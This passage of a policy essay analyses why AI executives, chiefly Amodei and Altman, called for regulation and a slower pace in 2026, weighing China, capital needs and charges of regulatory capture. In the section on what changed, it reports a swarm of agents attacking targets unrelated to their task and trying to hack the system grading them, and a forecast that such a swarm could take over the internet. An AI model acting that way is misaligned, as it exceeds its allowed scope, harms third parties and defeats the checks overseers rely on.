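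Concern about China still limited how far the proposal went. Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wanted America to keep its export controls while it negotiated. He supported three bills in Congress on chips and chip-making equipment. He also praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that the administration favoured steps similar to embedded evaluators in its new Accord on Super Intelligence.

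Critics attacked the outline from opposite sides. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called it "regulatory capture". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but called Anthropic's safety standards still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic has long said that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices. Mowshowitz objected that a company racing to stay in the lead also pushes its rivals to race. He added that Amodei had admitted a company could set a good example from second place.

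### What had changed since 2025

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He believed AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

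The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thought that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The attack made this forecast easier to believe. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for longer would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 gave researchers something useful to study. This is a reasonable argument for waiting until 2026 to slow down, but it does little to explain OpenAI's retreat from licensing, since in 2023 Altman had already wanted to prepare for the more powerful models he expected.

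Researchers' warnings had become more public and more extreme. In the week before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, echoed the claim. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin saw these warnings as part of a broader shift in public opinion, which he attributed to the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research relevant to biological weapons, and people's growing experience of AI in their own lives.

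The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections. Data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were pressing Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

The election may help explain why so many executives spoke on the same weekend, but it explains less about what they proposed, because several had been moving in that direction for months. Amodei had asked for compulsory tests in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and had signed the employees' letter in July. For OpenAI, the attack looks more important. The company asked California for stricter rules within weeks of it, when it needed to fix a safety problem and repair its reputation.

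### Sceptical readings

Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, one would expect the companies to have supported mild federal rules that replaced stricter state ones. Amodei's November outline does not fit this well, because he wanted to let states go further and courts award damages. OpenAI's position fits somewhat better, because Lehane said his ideal was a federal framework, though he also promised to keep supporting state safety laws.

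Others thought Anthropic was protecting its market position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. A slowdown could help preserve its lead. Karpf did not think this made Amodei's concern false, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. The theory also has to explain why Altman agreed when his company was losing ground to Anthropic. He had just told Fortune that OpenAI would put off its own share sale beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

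The split among the companies partly follows their interests. Huang, who opposed new laws, sells chips to companies that want to train larger models. But concern about the pace of AI extended to senior people at Meta. Its chief AI scientist and one of its vice presidents signed the employees' letter, while Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election trick. Both companies had agreed to admit evaluators, which is different from slowing down, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November.

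The test is unfair to a company that would sincerely prefer a joint slowdown. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion if both race and $12 billion if both slow down and avoid a costly accident. If only one slows down, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. Each company has a reason to race, even though both would prefer the $12 billion. A company therefore reveals very little about its motives by refusing to slow down while a rival races, or by calling for a joint slowdown, which commits it to almost nothing until somebody enforces one.

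Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) observed that few people trusted the companies enough to take them at their word. Whether the companies support a bill that limits their own models when Congress is about to vote on it will be a better measure of their sincerity.

### Altman's account of the years since 2023

Altman has blamed Congress for the lack of rules. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he said that after his first testimony he had expected Congress to establish a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He thought it had failed to act because the technology moved so quickly, because people found it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation, and because it was "very hard to get Congress to do big things".

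Congress does struggle to pass large laws, but Altman doesn't mention that his own company backed away from compulsory rules. That retreat came too late to cause Congress's inaction in 2023, when he still wanted a licensing agency, but it gave Congress less reason to act in 2025, when a clear request from the best-known AI company might have mattered.

In the same interview, Altman praised the administration's review of OpenAI's coming Astra model as a "productive process". He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He was therefore more comfortable with government review than in 2025, at least when he could describe it as voluntary. He also criticised "doomerism" that people used to gain power or control, and optimism that ignored the risks.

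### What the five causes would have predicted

The accusation of regulatory capture did not stop the executives from asking for oversight again. Sacks repeated it within hours of the essay, and they did not withdraw their support. OpenAI's request is the more useful evidence, because Anthropic had already ignored the same charge in 2025. OpenAI asked for compulsory national rules when critics were as ready as ever to call them a barrier to smaller firms. The accusation may have embarrassed Altman in 2023, but embarrassment by itself was not enough to keep him from asking again.

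Both companies asked for more law after June 2026, when a government letter led Anthropic to switch off two of its best models. Nothing in SB 1047 would have been so abrupt, so if that bill had taught the companies to fear binding rules, the letter should have made them more hostile to regulation. One likely reason it didn't is that in 2024 a company that defeated a bill could expect to face no rule at all, while in 2026 it might face a sudden order from the Commerce Department. Even a strict law could then look attractive if it was predictable. During the GPT-5.6 episode, OpenAI complained that companies and the government were working without settled standards.

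The companies' growing need for capital gave executives a strong reason to keep quiet about slowing down. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the essay, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The need for money was therefore not enough to keep the executives from calling for a slower pace. This tests only part of the explanation, because OpenAI mostly used talk of a race to ask for power lines, permits and loans, and it can call for slower model development without withdrawing those requests.

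The administration's influence is much harder to test, because its position changed before the companies' did. The White House began to consider reviewing models in May, and the executives made their strongest statements between June and September. The companies may have been following the government's lead, but the timing fits equally well if Mythos alarmed both. By June, Amodei was also asking for tougher rules than the White House wanted. Trump's "hoax" remark is better evidence than the timing, because executives who were simply matching the president should have gone quiet after it. Amodei instead published a more detailed plan two months later.

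The executives called for a slower pace even though a Chinese model had beaten the newest American ones at a type of coding that July. Chinese competition was therefore not enough to keep them committed to racing, but it still affected what they would support. Under Amodei's rule, each month that Chinese developers gain on American ones leaves one month less for slowing down, however dangerous the models have become.
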